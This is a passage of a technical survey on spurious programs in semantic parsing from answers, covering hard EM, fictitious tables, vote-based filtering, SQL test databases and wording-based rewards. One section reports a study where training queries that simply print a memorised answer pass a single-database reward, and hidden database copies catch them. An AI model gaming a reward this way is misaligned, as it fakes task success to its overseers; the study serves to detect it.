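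Hard EM can nevertheless recover, because it rescores the whole list at every update and training on other questions keeps changing the scores. In one DROP example, the answer is 10 and the right calculation is 34 − 24. After 1,000 steps, the calculation that the model ranked highest among those giving 10 was "eight + two", which uses two numbers from an unrelated sentence. By 2,000 steps it was 34 − 24. A model trained with MML made the same change only between 8,000 and 16,000 steps. Recovery isn't guaranteed, so on some tasks Min and colleagues mixed MML updates into the training. On TriviaQA, where the "program" is the choice of one mention of the answer in a document, this raised the F1 score from 55.8 to 58.1. Without the MML updates, hard EM did no better than MML.

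### When to spread the weight and when to concentrate it

The meritocratic update and hard EM shift β in opposite directions from its value in MML, and each has outperformed MML in at least one experiment. The table lists the comparisons in which only the weights differ.

| Task | Equal weights | MML | Likeliest program only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene (Guu and colleagues) | 42.4% | 33.5% | – |
| Tangram (Guu and colleagues) | 23.5% | 34.3% | – |
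| SQA (Misra and colleagues) | 31.3% | 31.0% | 41.6% |
| WikiTableQuestions (Liang and colleagues) | 36.8% | 39.7% | 39.3% |
| WikiSQL (Liang and colleagues) | 70.1% | 70.7% | 70.2% |
| WikiSQL (Min and colleagues) | – | 70.6% | 84.4% |

In the two WikiSQL rows, MML scored almost the same in both systems, but concentrating on one program added nothing in the first and nearly 14 points in the second. Min and colleagues attribute the gain to their complete list of candidates. The first system used only programs found by a search and kept just five per question. If the correct query is missing from the list, the most likely program on it must be spurious. This explanation fits Misra and colleagues' account, but the two systems also used different networks, and nobody has varied the list alone.

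Concentration also suits tasks in which each question has one natural program. WikiSQL questions usually have one, but an instruction in Scene may have several good programs, so favoring one before the parser is reliable is riskier there.

Equal weights seem most useful for finding programs. In *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019) found that a parser trained with equal weights discovered more programs that gave the correct answer than one trained with MAPO, because equal weights keep many different programs likely enough to lead the search to new ones. They therefore used equal weights to fill the buffer and MAPO to train the final parser. Test accuracy rose from 72.4% to 74.2% on WikiSQL and from 42.9% to 43.3% on WikiTableQuestions.

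Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much spurious solutions hurt an agent that already has the correct ones. The agent had to follow written directions through a maze, and its buffer held the correct route for every training maze. It reached the goal in 92.6% of new mazes. When they added routes that reached the goal without following the directions, its success rate on new mazes fell to 69.8%, although it still solved nearly all the training mazes. MAPO weights routes by how strongly the agent already favors them, which was not enough to separate the correct routes from the spurious ones.

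Equal weights are safer when at least one listed program is known to be correct. In *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions*, Ni, Inala and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write short programs for school maths problems. They started with one reference program per problem and added others that the model found. Equal weights worked better than MML or the meritocratic update. However, they had to remove trivial variants, such as a program with an extra line that multiplies by 1, because every copy would otherwise have received a full share of the update.

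Sparse MML, a compromise from *Learning from Executions for Semantic Parsing* (2021), assumes that only one or a few candidate programs are correct, so it can give weight to several programs and none to the rest.

The same imbalance has reappeared in language models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of solutions to each problem and rewards the correct ones. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports that this training mostly strengthens correct solutions that were already likely, and almost never the rarest ones. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) proposes a remedy similar to the meritocratic update. It groups the correct solutions by strategy and redistributes the credit so that a common strategy doesn't get most of it just because it appears more often. A solution still counts as correct if its final answer is correct, so the remedy can also strengthen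 a rare solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

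## Testing programs on other data

Running programs on different data can often separate a correct program from a spurious one. Changing the weights of an update can't do this by itself, because both programs return the given answer. A spurious program gets the right answer through a coincidence in one table or picture, such as a relay taking longer than a 400-metre race, and the coincidence usually disappears when the data change. This test requires the right answer for the new data, which researchers have obtained from crowd workers, extra labelled pictures, a vote among the programs themselves and annotated queries.

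### Fictitious tables

Pasupat and Liang call an altered table a *fictitious world*. They make one by resampling each column of the original table separately. If the cells in a column are all different, they shuffle them. Otherwise they draw cells at random with replacement, so a value can become more or less common. They keep sorted columns sorted, and they make sure that any table entry mentioned in the question still appears, since a question about 1st places makes little sense on a table without one. One altered version of the race table looks like this, leaving out the Event column:

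| Venue | Year | Time | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2001 | 46.62 | 7th |
| Germany | 2003 | 180.32 | 1st |
| China | 2005 | 47.12 | 1st |
| Hungary | 2007 | 182.05 | 7th |

The last win is now in China. The program that takes the last 1st-place row returns China, while the one that takes the largest winning time returns Germany.

The average of 1,237 groups per question mentioned earlier comes from running the answer-correct programs on 30 such tables. To check that 30 were enough, Pasupat and Liang repeated the grouping with 300 tables, and only 5% of the programs split off from their original groups.

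Adding more tables of the same kind cannot distinguish all programs, however. Because the Year column stays sorted, "the last row" and "the latest year" give the same answer on every altered race table. That does no harm here, but keeping a column sorted can also leave a spurious program undetected. If a table lists players from the highest score to the lowest, the altered versions will too. When the question is which nation's player scored the most points, a program that returns the nation in the first row would then be correct on every version.

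### Choosing which tables people answer

Pasupat and Liang couldn't tell from the groups alone which one was correct, so they asked crowd workers to answer the question on some of the altered tables. Thirty tables per question would have been too many, so they picked the five whose answers would be most useful for identifying the correct group.

Suppose there are *N* groups and each is equally likely to be the correct one. A choice of tables sorts the groups into sets, where the groups in a set give the same answers on all the chosen tables. If set *t* contains *n*ₜ groups, the correct group is in it with probability *n*ₜ/*N*. The workers' answers then point to that set but can't narrow it down further, which leaves log₂ *n*ₜ bits of uncertainty. The expected uncertainty after the workers have answered is therefore

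H = (1/*N*) · Σ *n*ₜ log₂ *n*ₜ, summed over the sets *t*.

Here is how the formula works for the three groups in the paper's example.

| Group | First altered table | Second altered table |
|---|---|---|
| Last 1st-place row, and equivalents | China | Finland |
| Largest winning time | Germany | China |
| Other spurious programs | China | China |

Before anyone answers, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The first table separates the second group from the other two, so H = (2 · log₂ 2 + 1 · log₂ 1)/3 = 2/3 bit. The second table separates the first group from the other two, which also leaves 2/3 bit. With both tables, each group has a different pair of answers, so no uncertainty remains.

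For real questions, Pasupat and Liang computed H for all 142,506 ways of choosing five tables out of 30 and used the set with the lowest value. They first tested this method with perfect answers, which they got by running their hand-written programs for 252 questions on the chosen tables. These answers ruled out 98.3% of the spurious programs. Only one group of programs survived for 32.7% of the questions, and at most three survived for 51.3%. With five randomly chosen tables, these figures were 22.6% and 36.5%.

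Removing 98.3% of spurious programs can still leave many. A question that starts with 20,000 would keep 340. However, when several groups survived, one was usually large, and the others were small and contained odd programs, such as the one that subtracts 1 from the year in the last row.

Answers from real crowd workers were less reliable. Pasupat and Liang used the 177 questions for which at least two workers agreed on the answer for the original table. For 11.3% of these, the workers' answers on the altered tables eliminated every program, and for another 9% they eliminated the correct programs but left some spurious ones. The filter therefore lost the correct programs for about a fifth of the questions. For the remaining questions, it removed 92.1% of the spurious programs.

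Some of the failures were mistakes by workers, but others came from the tables. Shuffling columns independently can produce a table in which a person died before being born, and workers may disagree about how to answer a question about it. A looser rule, which keeps a program if its answers differ from the workers' on at most one table, cut the share of questions that lost every program from 11.3% to 3%, but it also removed fewer of the spurious programs, 78% instead of 92.1%.

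Pasupat and Liang did not train a parser on the filtered programs, so it is unclear how much the filter would have improved accuracy. Each question also needs five more answers, which adds back some of the annotation work that learning from answers was meant to avoid.

### Four pictures for each sentence

The NLVR dataset, described in *A Corpus of Natural Language for Visual Reasoning* (Suhr, Lewis and colleagues, 2017), includes extra worlds. Each picture has three boxes with one to eight objects in each. The objects are black, blue or yellow triangles, squares or circles in three sizes. A computer generated the pictures in sets of four. It drew the first two independently, then made the third and fourth by moving the objects of the first and second, respectively, between the boxes.

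A writer saw all four pictures and had to write one sentence that was true of two of them and false of the other two. A picture and its reshuffled copy contain the same objects, which discourages simple sentences about which objects a picture contains. Writers instead wrote sentences such as "There is a box with 2 triangles of same color nearly touching each other". Workers then judged again whether each sentence was true of each picture, and 8.2% of the labels changed. The dataset has 3,962 different sentences. These make 92,244 sentence-picture pairs because Suhr and colleagues also included every ordering of the three boxes. The sentence is true of the picture in about 56% of the pairs.

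A program whose results were like coin flips would be right on a single picture with probability 1/2, but on all four with probability 1/16. Goldman and colleagues therefore proposed rewarding a program only when it gets all four right. Their best parser reached 85.7% accuracy and 67.4% four-image consistency on the development data. When they rewarded each picture separately, accuracy fell to 58.2% and consistency to 11.2%, little better than guessing. Four labels are not always enough, however. A version of Guu and colleagues' method that also required all four right answers had a consistency of only 7.1%, close to the 1/16 expected from guessing.

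Real spurious programs pass the four-picture test more often than coin flips would, partly because many of them are nearly correct. A program that gives the same result as the correct one on 90% of pictures would pass with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, if the pictures were independent. But two of the pictures reuse the objects of the other two. A program that ignores the boxes and only counts colours gives the same result for a picture and its copy, so the copy doesn't test it any further. Also, after the second round of judging, some sentences are true of all four pictures, and any program that always returns true passes on those sentences.

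### A vote among the programs

Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, test programs on more worlds without collecting more answers. (This Lee is not the author of the survey cited earlier.) They take the answer-correct programs that a search has found for a sentence, run them all on other pictures or tables from the training data, and treat the most common result on each as the right one. Correct programs should agree with each other everywhere, while spurious ones should go wrong in different ways.

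Let *r*ᵢ(*j*) be the result of program *i* on world *j*, and *r*\*(*j*) the most common result on that world among all the programs. The score of program *i* is the share of the *n* worlds on which it agrees with the majority:

*s*ᵢ = (1/*n*) · (number of worlds *j* with *r*ᵢ(*j*) = *r*\*(*j*)).

Training then ignores programs that score below a threshold. For example, suppose the sentence is "There is a blue square" and the search has found three programs. The first checks whether a blue square exists, the second whether the number of blue squares is at least 1, and the third whether a black circle exists. On four other pictures, the first two return true, false, true, false, and the third returns true, true, false, false. The first two match the majority answer on every picture and score 1, while the third matches it on two pictures and scores 0.5. But if the search had found two versions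 of the black-circle program and only one of the blue-square program, training would have ignored the correct program.

Even a small minority of correct programs is enough to decide the vote on a picture if the spurious programs split evenly between true and false. The method fails when many spurious programs make the same mistake.

For each NLVR sentence, Lee and colleagues used the pictures from the 20 most similar sentences, usually 80 in all, because these are more likely to reveal differences between the programs. On WikiTableQuestions, a program that mentions the column Wins can't run on a table without that column. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the column names and entries in a question's programs with random ones of the same type from another table, making the same replacements in every program. A program that returns the team with the most wins might become one that returns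 the nation with the most silver medals.

Table questions can have many answers, so the most common result may have only a small share of the votes. Lee and colleagues used a "soft" score for these questions. They counted how many programs give the same result as program *i* on each world, added up the counts and divided by the highest total. A program with a popular result therefore gets some credit even if another result is slightly more common.

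| Parser | Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR, general operators | four-image consistency | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| NLVR, general operators and an extra consistency reward | four-image consistency | 72.5% | 73.7% |
| WikiTableQuestions | right answers on test questions | 44.4% | 44.8% |

The NLVR figures are averages over the two test sets. Both parsers use the general operators of Gupta and colleagues, and both gained 1.2 points. On WikiTableQuestions, the gain was 0.4 points over the base parser as Lee and colleagues trained it, or 0.3 points over the 44.5% its developers reported. Accuracy on the development questions did not improve, so this gain may be little more than chance.

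On NLVR, filtering programs by vote helped less than the wider search it required. In a first attempt with an ordinary beam, filtering lowered performance, presumably because the beam held too few programs for a useful vote. Enlarging the beam until it held a program with all the operators suggested by the sentence's words raised consistency from 69.9% to 74.0% before any filtering.

The filter also depended on hand-written knowledge of the vocabulary. Lee and colleagues gave more votes to programs that contained more of the expected operators. With equal votes, consistency was 74.1%, almost the same as with no filter. Weighting the votes by the parser's probabilities lowered it to 72.5%, probably because this gave more weight to spurious programs that already had high probabilities.

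To see which programs the vote removed, Lee and colleagues labelled the programs for 30 NLVR training sentences by hand.

| Minimum score to keep a program | Removed programs that were spurious | Spurious programs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 40.0% |
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 57.8% |
| 1.0 | 99.4% | 82.0% |

The filter rarely removed a correct program. Correct programs had an average score of 0.997, but spurious programs averaged 0.899, so most of them were also close to the majority. The strictest threshold removed twice as many spurious programs as the loosest, yet the parser did best with the loosest. The labels come from the last round of training, when the parser was already good. In earlier rounds, a strict threshold may have removed too many correct programs and narrowed the search.

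The vote went wrong on the sentence "There are 2 black blocks". A program that checks for at least two black blocks got a perfect score, but so did one that checks only whether any object exists. The second program always returns true because every picture contains objects, so the majority result must have been "true" on every picture used for the vote. A program that ignores the sentence could therefore still score perfectly. Two programs that check for exactly two black blocks scored only 0.62, and the filter removed them.

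Lee and colleagues treat "exactly two" as the correct reading and "at least two" as the error. Goldman and colleagues had taken the opposite view of sentences beginning "there are 2", listing "exactly 2" among their parser's mistakes. Testing on more pictures can show that two programs differ, but someone must still decide what the sentence means to determine which program is spurious.

### Test databases for SQL

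When a question comes with an annotated query, running that query gives the right answer on any new database. Researchers can therefore check a trained parser's queries thoroughly, although this doesn't help a parser that learns from answers alone. Two queries are *semantically equivalent* if they give the same result on every possible database. Semantic equivalence is undecidable in general, so researchers test queries on a well-chosen collection of databases instead.

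Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, choose databases to expose deliberate mistakes. They create "neighbour" queries by changing one thing at a time in the annotated query. If the annotated query selects people aged 34 or over whose names contain "Alice", one neighbour selects people over 34, another lowers the limit to 33, another replaces "Alice" with "Bob" and another drops a condition. Queries in the Spider dataset have about 94 neighbours on average. Databases that expose all these mistakes must include people just above, just below and exactly at the age limit, and would probably expose other mistakes too.

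A program fills the databases with random values of the right type and keeps references between tables valid. It also mixes in values from the annotated query and close variants of them, such as 34, 35 and "aAlicegg", because purely random numbers and names would almost never meet the query's conditions. Zhong and colleagues generated 1,000 databases for each set of table definitions. They checked them in turn and kept a database only if it distinguished a neighbour from the annotated query when no earlier database had done so. They call the databases kept for each query, 42 on average, a *distilled test suite*.

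The databases that came with Spider missed 5% of the neighbours, whereas the 1,000 random ones missed less than 1%. Most of the remaining neighbours were equivalent to the original query, and a few differed only in rare cases. For example, a database can distinguish "dogs younger than average" from "dogs no older than average" only if it contains a dog of exactly average age.

Zhong and colleagues then tested queries from 21 parsers. On average, 6.5% of a parser's queries returned the same result as the annotated query on the original database but failed the test suite. They also examined 100 queries that passed the test suite but failed Spider's official metric, which compares query clauses. All 100 were equivalent to their annotated queries.

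The suites cover every part of the annotated query but not every part of the parser's query, so a query with an extra condition that matters only in extreme cases could pass. Zhong and colleagues had not seen parsers make such mistakes, but warned that this could change once researchers optimise for the measure. The suites can also reject a reasonable query, because random data can be unrealistic. In a database of basketball results, "team A won" and "team A scored more" should mean the same, but a random database may record a win for the team with fewer points.

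### Searching for a counterexample

A computer can also search directly for a database on which two queries differ, instead of testing them on random databases. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) translates both queries into logical constraints and uses a solver to search for a small database that satisfies the constraints but gives different results. If one query selects rows with an id above 1 and the other selects rows with an id above 2, a single row with id 2 is enough to distinguish them. If the solver finds no such database with up to five rows per table, *SpotIt* treats the queries as equivalent, although a larger database might still distinguish them.

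Applying the method to ten systems on the development questions of BIRD, a large text-to-SQL dataset, lowered their measured accuracy by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The solver usually found a counterexample within a few seconds. But a counterexample shows only that the two queries differ, not which one is wrong. In a sample of 50 such cases from the system with the highest official accuracy, the system's query was wrong in 26%, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the annotated query was wrong in most of the rest. One annotated query, for example, should select patients whose test result is neither "-" nor "+-", but a slip in the SQL makes it exclude only "-". On 36 questions, all ten systems' answers matched the annotated query's on the original database but differed on another database, and the systems were wrong on only two of these questions. The fall in accuracy therefore can't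 be read as a rate of spurious queries.

*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) uses a language model to write a test database from the question and the table definitions, without showing it the annotated query. A second step checks the data for broken references and lack of variety, and requests a new version if necessary. When a system's query had to return the same result as the annotated one on both the original and the new database, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 14.1 points, depending on the system, the dataset and the model that wrote the data. The largest drop was from 40%, for GPT 5.4 on Spider 2.0, a collection of harder business questions. On 7% to 20% of the generated databases, the annotated query returns nothing. These databases are poor tests because many wrong queries return nothing too.

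### Tests without an annotated query

A system that has written several queries for a new question must choose one without knowing the answer. Systems usually take the most common result, which fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. Li, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *DPC*, group the queries by result, take one from each of the two largest groups, and have a language model write a small database on which the two queries give different results. The model then writes a Python program to answer the question from this database, and the system picks the query whose result is closer to the program's. This improved accuracy by up to 2.2 points over strong alternatives such as majority voting. *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances* (2026) describes a similar method in which the small database is part of the real one and a language model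 gives the answer directly.

Both methods resemble the fictitious tables, except that a language model replaces the crowd workers. The small databases make the answer easier to work out, but they don't help when the model misreads the question and repeats the same mistake in Python.

### Altered databases in the reward

Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, use altered databases during training. Their model writes SQL for questions about a fictional shop and can explore only the original database. To decide the reward, they also run its final query on two or three hidden copies with a few changes. One question is how many different customers bought a grocery product in 2025. The model counted orders instead of customers, but both counts are 10 on the original database. On a copy where two customers placed several orders, the right answer is 12 and the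 model's query returns 15.

Before training, the researchers tested the reward on queries they already knew to be right or wrong. Some of the wrong queries had realistic bugs, and others were deliberate cheats, such as a query that just prints the answer.

| Queries given the full reward | Original database only | With hidden copies |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with realistic bugs | 29.5% | 16.8% |
| Deliberate cheats | 54.1% | 1.9% |
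| Correct queries | 100% | 100% |

Testing on a single larger database could not replace testing on changed data. With 150 customers instead of 50, only 7.8% of the buggy queries passed, but every query with a memorised answer written into it still did. A larger database makes it less likely that a buggy query returns the right answer by coincidence, but changing the data also catches memorised answers.

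The stricter reward did not produce a better parser on the shop questions. Over three training runs each, 8.4% of the queries written by models trained with hidden copies passed on all the test databases, compared with 11.7% for models trained on the original database alone. On Spider, the models trained with hidden copies did 1.6 points better, but both differences varied so much between runs that neither is conclusive. Rai and colleagues think the copies had little effect because the two rewards differed on only 5% to 7% of the model's attempts.

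Hidden copies might matter more where coincidences are common. In Zhu and Choi's 300 steps of training on BIRD-style questions, a solver of the kind used in *SpotIt* flagged between 28.8% and 38.4% of the rewarded queries as wrong, for an average false positive rate of 32.8%. That solver can use any small database as a counterexample, however unrealistic, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from a few altered copies of a shop's records.

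## Using the wording of the question to reject spurious programs

Testing a program on other data requires extra answers or a reliable vote. The wording of the question also provides evidence, and it is already in the training data. On the race table, the program that subtracts 1 from the year in the last row returns Thailand, but no part of it corresponds to "1st place", so a person could reject it without looking at a second table.

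Several methods try to automate this judgment. They all assume that words correspond fairly consistently to parts of programs across questions. For example, if a question contains "1st place", its program should usually include a condition on the position.

### The same phrase in two sentences

The *consistency reward* of Gupta and colleagues compares the programs for two NLVR sentences that share a phrase. In their example, the sentences are "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object". The first program has to check that such an object exists and the second has to count boxes, but both should translate "a yellow object above a black object" the same way.

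The method uses the parser's *attention weights* to find the parts of a program that belong to the shared phrase. Each time the parser writes a piece of a program, it gives every word in the sentence a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Words with higher weights have more influence on the choice of that piece. If the words of the shared phrase have a total weight of at least 0.6, the method counts the piece as belonging to the phrase. In the correct program for the first sentence, this should select the operators *yellow*, *above* and *black* but not the check for existence.

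The method then uses the F1 score to measure how much the selected pieces of the two programs overlap. Suppose the program for the second sentence also has *yellow*, *above* and *black*. The correct program for the first sentence then scores 1. A spurious program that only checks for a black object has one of the three operators. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3, so its F1 score is 0.5.

The correct program for the second sentence is also unknown. The parser therefore produces several candidates for it, discards those that give a wrong answer, and averages the F1 scores over the rest, weighted by their probabilities:

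C(*z*) = Σ *p*(*z*′ | *x*′) · F1(*z*, *z*′), summed over the answer-correct programs *z*′ for the related sentence *x*′.

Training adds C(*z*) to the usual reward for right answers.

This average makes the reward depend on the weights the parser already gives to programs. Suppose that, for the second sentence, the parser gives a weight of 0.7 to a program with all three operators and 0.3 to one with only *black*. For the first sentence, the correct program then gets a consistency reward of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the one that only checks for a black object gets 0.65. If the weights are swapped, the rewards are swapped too, and training favours the spurious program.

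The score also doesn't depend on the order of the operators. A program that looks for a black object above a yellow one has the same three operators and would get the maximum score, so only checking it against the pictures can show that it is wrong.

Gupta and colleagues chose the shared phrases by hand. They wrote 11 sets of equivalent phrases, such as "block on a block" and "block over a block" with slots for the colours, and filled the slots with every colour, number and shape in the dataset. This gave 1,579 pairs and covered 1,420 of the 3,163 training sentences.

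### A better language and a disappointing retest

The consistency reward makes sense only if the correct programs for two related sentences share parts. In the older program language they often did not, because of the shortcuts described earlier. For "There is a tower with exactly one block", the older language had a shortcut that selects boxes by the number of objects in them. It had no shortcut for "There is a tower with a black item on the top", so that program just checked for a black object at the top, without referring to a box. "There is a tower" therefore had two translations, and a consistency reward would have penalised correct programs. With the general operator that replaced the shortcuts, both programs search for a box whose contents pass a test.

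Gupta and colleagues first measured the new language on its own and then added the reward. Lee and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the wider search they had built for their majority vote. The table gives four-image consistency, which, despite the similar name, depends only on answers. The test figures are averages over the two test sets.

| Version | Original search, development | Original search, test | Wider search, development | Wider search, test |
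|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older language | 64.8% | 62.8% | – | – |
| New language | 73.6% | 69.9% | 77.8% | 74.0% |
| New language and consistency reward | 75.9% | 72.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |

On the development set, the new language added 8.8 points and the reward added another 2.3. With the wider search, the reward no longer helped, and the test result was 1.5 points lower with it.

One possible reason is that the wider search already used similar information, because it looked for programs with the operators that a hand-made word list suggested. Comparing sentences may therefore have added little. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results support the redesigned language more strongly than the other change.

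### Sentences with the details removed

Two NLVR sentences can also have the same structure without sharing many words. Goldman and colleagues give as examples "There are exactly 3 yellow squares touching the wall" and "There are at least 2 blue circles touching the wall". Replacing each detail with its category turns both into "There are [quantifier] [number] [colour] [shape] touching the wall". Making the same replacements in the two sentences' programs gives one *abstract program* for both.

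Goldman and colleagues defined seven categories and linked 25 words to program symbols, such as "yellow" to the test for yellow objects. About 200 abstract sentences covered half of the training sentences. The researchers wrote programs by hand for 106 abstract sentences and used these programs in two ways.

The first use was to generate training data. Filling the slots of the 106 patterns with different words produced 6,158 sentences paired with programs, and they trained a parser on these pairs with ordinary supervised learning. Training on answers then started from this parser, so the search no longer began with random parameters.

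The parser also uses abstraction in a cache during training on answers. For each abstract sentence, the cache records the abstract programs the parser has tried and the average reward of each. When another sentence has the same structure, the parser takes the ten abstract programs with the highest averages, fills in the new sentence's details, and adds them to the final beam. It also adds the beginnings of these programs at every step of the search, so that it can complete them differently.

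The averages help separate correct programs from spurious ones. Suppose all the yellow squares in the four pictures for the first sentence touch the wall. A program that leaves out the wall and only counts yellow squares then gives the right answers. If ten sentences share this structure and the program without the wall works for three of them, its average reward is 0.3, while the correct program's is 1. The spurious program would have to succeed by coincidence on many sets of pictures to stay in the cache.

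The next table shows what happened on the development set when Goldman and colleagues removed parts of the method.

| Version | Accuracy | Four-image consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.7% | 67.4% |
| Cache adds complete programs only | 82.3% | 62.2% |
| No cache | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| Cache, but no training on generated sentences | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| Neither, but initial training on real sentences that match the 106 patterns | 58.2% | 17.6% |

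Training only on the generated sentences, without any answers, gave an accuracy of 77.7% and a consistency of 52.4%. Further training on answers without the cache therefore brought almost no improvement. The answers became useful once the parser could compare rewards across sentences.

The patterns were too rigid to parse most sentences. A simple system that looked for an exact match with one of the 106 patterns, and otherwise answered "true", had a consistency of 32.7% on the public test set, compared with 65.0% for the full method. In about half of the errors that Goldman and colleagues examined, the sentence used several clauses to describe an object, as in "there is a box with a yellow circle and three blue items". The parser sometimes dropped one condition and looked only for the three blue items.

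This method needs programs written by people, which training on answers was supposed to avoid. It used only 106, however, and they worked because NLVR has so few colours, shapes and relations.

### Steering the search towards familiar words

Open tables have too many column names for anyone to put them all into categories. The *policy shaping* method of Misra and colleagues instead scores a program by how well its words match the question:

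critique(*z*) = match(*z*) + pairs(*z*).

The match term is the share of words in the program's column names and table entries that also appear in the question. The other term counts how many of 40 hand-picked word pairs have one member in the question and the other in the program. For example, "most" is paired with the maximum operator and "not" with the "not equal" operator. Misra and colleagues chose common English superlatives and comparatives for the list and did not fit it to their dataset.

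During training, the search multiplies the weight it usually gives each program by exp(5 · critique(*z*)). For the earlier question of which nation scored the most points, the correct program returns the nation with the maximum in the Points column. Both of its column names appear in the question and "most" matches the maximum operator, so it scores 2. A spurious program returns the nation with the lowest row number in the Index column. Only one of its two column names appears in the question and none of the pairs match, so it scores 0.5.

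The correct program therefore gains a factor of exp(5 × 1.5), or about 1,800, over the spurious one. Even if the parser alone favored the spurious program by 100 to 1, the search would now favor the correct one by about 18 to 1. The search still ranks programs first by how close their results are to the given answer, so the wording matters mainly when programs are equally close.

On SQA, policy shaping improved the better margin method by six points but MML by only 1.3. Misra and colleagues also checked the highest-scoring program in the beam at the end of training for 100 training examples. With the margin method, 53 of these programs were spurious without policy shaping and 23 with it. In one corrected case, the question was which teams had more than 21 losses. The spurious program looked for teams with the same number of losses as the team in row 15, while the new one looked for teams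 with more than 21 losses.

The critique score guides only the search for training programs, and the trained parser answers new questions without it. When Misra and colleagues built the score into the parser permanently, accuracy on the development questions fell from 44.1% to 37.1%, below the 39.6% reached without any critique score. They suspected that such a strong preference for matching words prevents the parser from generalising.

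### One phrase for each part of the program

A spurious program may also use one word of the question twice. Wang, Titov and Lapata (2019), in *Learning Semantic Parsers from Denotations with Latent Structured Alignments and Abstract Programs*, discuss a question about how many silver medals Turkey won. The answer is 0. A correct program selects Turkey's row and returns the Silver entry. A spurious one finds the row with the most silver medals, moves up one row and returns the Silver entry there, which is also 0. It uses the Silver column both to choose the row and to choose what to return, although the question mentions silver only once.

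Wang and colleagues' parser first generates an abstract program with empty slots for rows and columns, such as "from [rows], return [column]". It then fills each slot by linking it to a stretch of the question. For the question about Turkey, the row slot should link to "nation of Turkey" and the column slot to the words about silver medals. These links form an *alignment*, which is latent, like the program.

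The alignment links each slot to exactly one stretch of the question, and the stretches for different slots cannot overlap. To narrow the choices further, a stretch for a row slot must contain a name, number or date that could serve as a condition, and a stretch for a column slot must be a single word.

To see what the rule against overlap does, suppose that the parser considers only two stretches, "Turkey" and "silver". Taken separately, the row slot gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the column slot gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both slots then lean towards "silver", which suits the spurious program. If they cannot share a stretch, only two alignments remain:

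- rows from "Turkey" and column from "silver", with weight 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
- rows from "silver" and column from "Turkey", with weight 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

After rescaling, the first alignment has a probability of 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86, which raises the row slot's weight on "Turkey" from 0.4 to 0.86. The parser uses dynamic programming to compute such weights over all permitted alignments and uses them to fill the slots. Wang and colleagues call this *structured attention*.

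Before training, they listed the answer-correct programs for each question, limiting the length of the abstract program. They found an average of 200 programs per question on WikiTableQuestions and 84 on WikiSQL, but these came from only 23 and 6 abstract programs respectively, so most of the ambiguity was in how to fill the slots. The table shows accuracy on the test questions.

| Parser | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
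|---|---|---|
| One stage | 38.3% | 74.7% |
| Abstract programs, slots choose words separately | 41.4% | 75.3% |
| Abstract programs, structured attention | 44.5% | 79.3% |

Wang and colleagues used the annotated queries in WikiSQL, which the parser was not given, to check whether the rules favoured correct programs. They looked at how each parser divided its probability among the programs that gave the right answer. The average log-probability of the correct programs was −0.37 with structured attention and −0.85 with separate attention. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.43. This is more direct evidence than a rise in accuracy, because it compares correct programs with spurious ones that return the same answer.

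Min and colleagues' hard EM did even better on WikiSQL with a different network and no alignment rules, so alignment is not the only way to get such results.

The rules can also be wrong. "Who got the same number of silvers as France?" mentions silver once, but the natural program uses the Silver column twice, to look up France's total and to find another nation with that total. Wang and colleagues left the "same as" operation out of their program language because it created too many spurious programs and helped with few questions. Of 130 sampled errors by the parser with structured attention, 43.8% came from missing operations or from names and numbers that the parser failed to recognise in the question.

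### Rebuilding the question from the program

If a program expresses a question, it should be possible to guess the question from the program. Cheng and Lapata (2018), in *Weakly-supervised Neural Semantic Parsing with a Generative Ranker*, applied this idea to questions about Freebase. Alongside the parser, they trained an *inverse parser*, a network that reads a program and predicts the words of the question.

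One of their questions asks which baseball teams Dave Eiland coached. The original parser preferred a program that returns the teams for which Eiland has batting statistics. This program gives the right answer only if the person coached the same teams they played for. A program that uses Freebase's relation for coaching jobs makes the word "coached" easier to predict, so it should get a higher reconstruction score.

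For a question *x*, the training procedure maximises the average of

log *p*(*x* | *z*) − log *q*(*z* | *x*)

over programs *z* from the parser. Here *p*(*x* | *z*) is the probability that the inverse parser gives to the question, and *q*(*z* | *x*) is the probability that the parser gives to the program. The second term discourages the parser from putting all its probability on one program. The parser still trains on answer-correct programs as well, since reconstruction alone doesn't require a right answer.

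An untrained inverse parser gives useless scores, so training has three phases. In the first, only the parser and a component that ranks its candidate programs learn from the answers. In the second, the inverse parser starts learning from the parser's programs but does not yet influence the parser. In the third, the reconstruction scores also update the parser.

This schedule can't remove the circularity completely. If the parser keeps proposing batting statistics for questions about coaching, the inverse parser can learn to produce "coached" from batting statistics. Cheng and Lapata therefore first trained the networks on a lexicon that pairs phrases with Freebase relations and entities. For example, it pairs "is influenced by" with the influence relation.

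The table shows average F1 scores on two datasets. GraphQuestions has 5,166 questions that crowd workers wrote from 500 Freebase queries, and SPADES has 93,319 sentences with a missing name to fill in.

| System | GraphQuestions | SPADES |
|---|---|---|
| Parser and ranker | 17.30 | 32.4 |
| With inverse parser | 17.33 | 33.1 |
| With lexicon for the inverse parser | 17.67 | 35.5 |
| With lexicon for both parsers | 18.22 | 37.6 |

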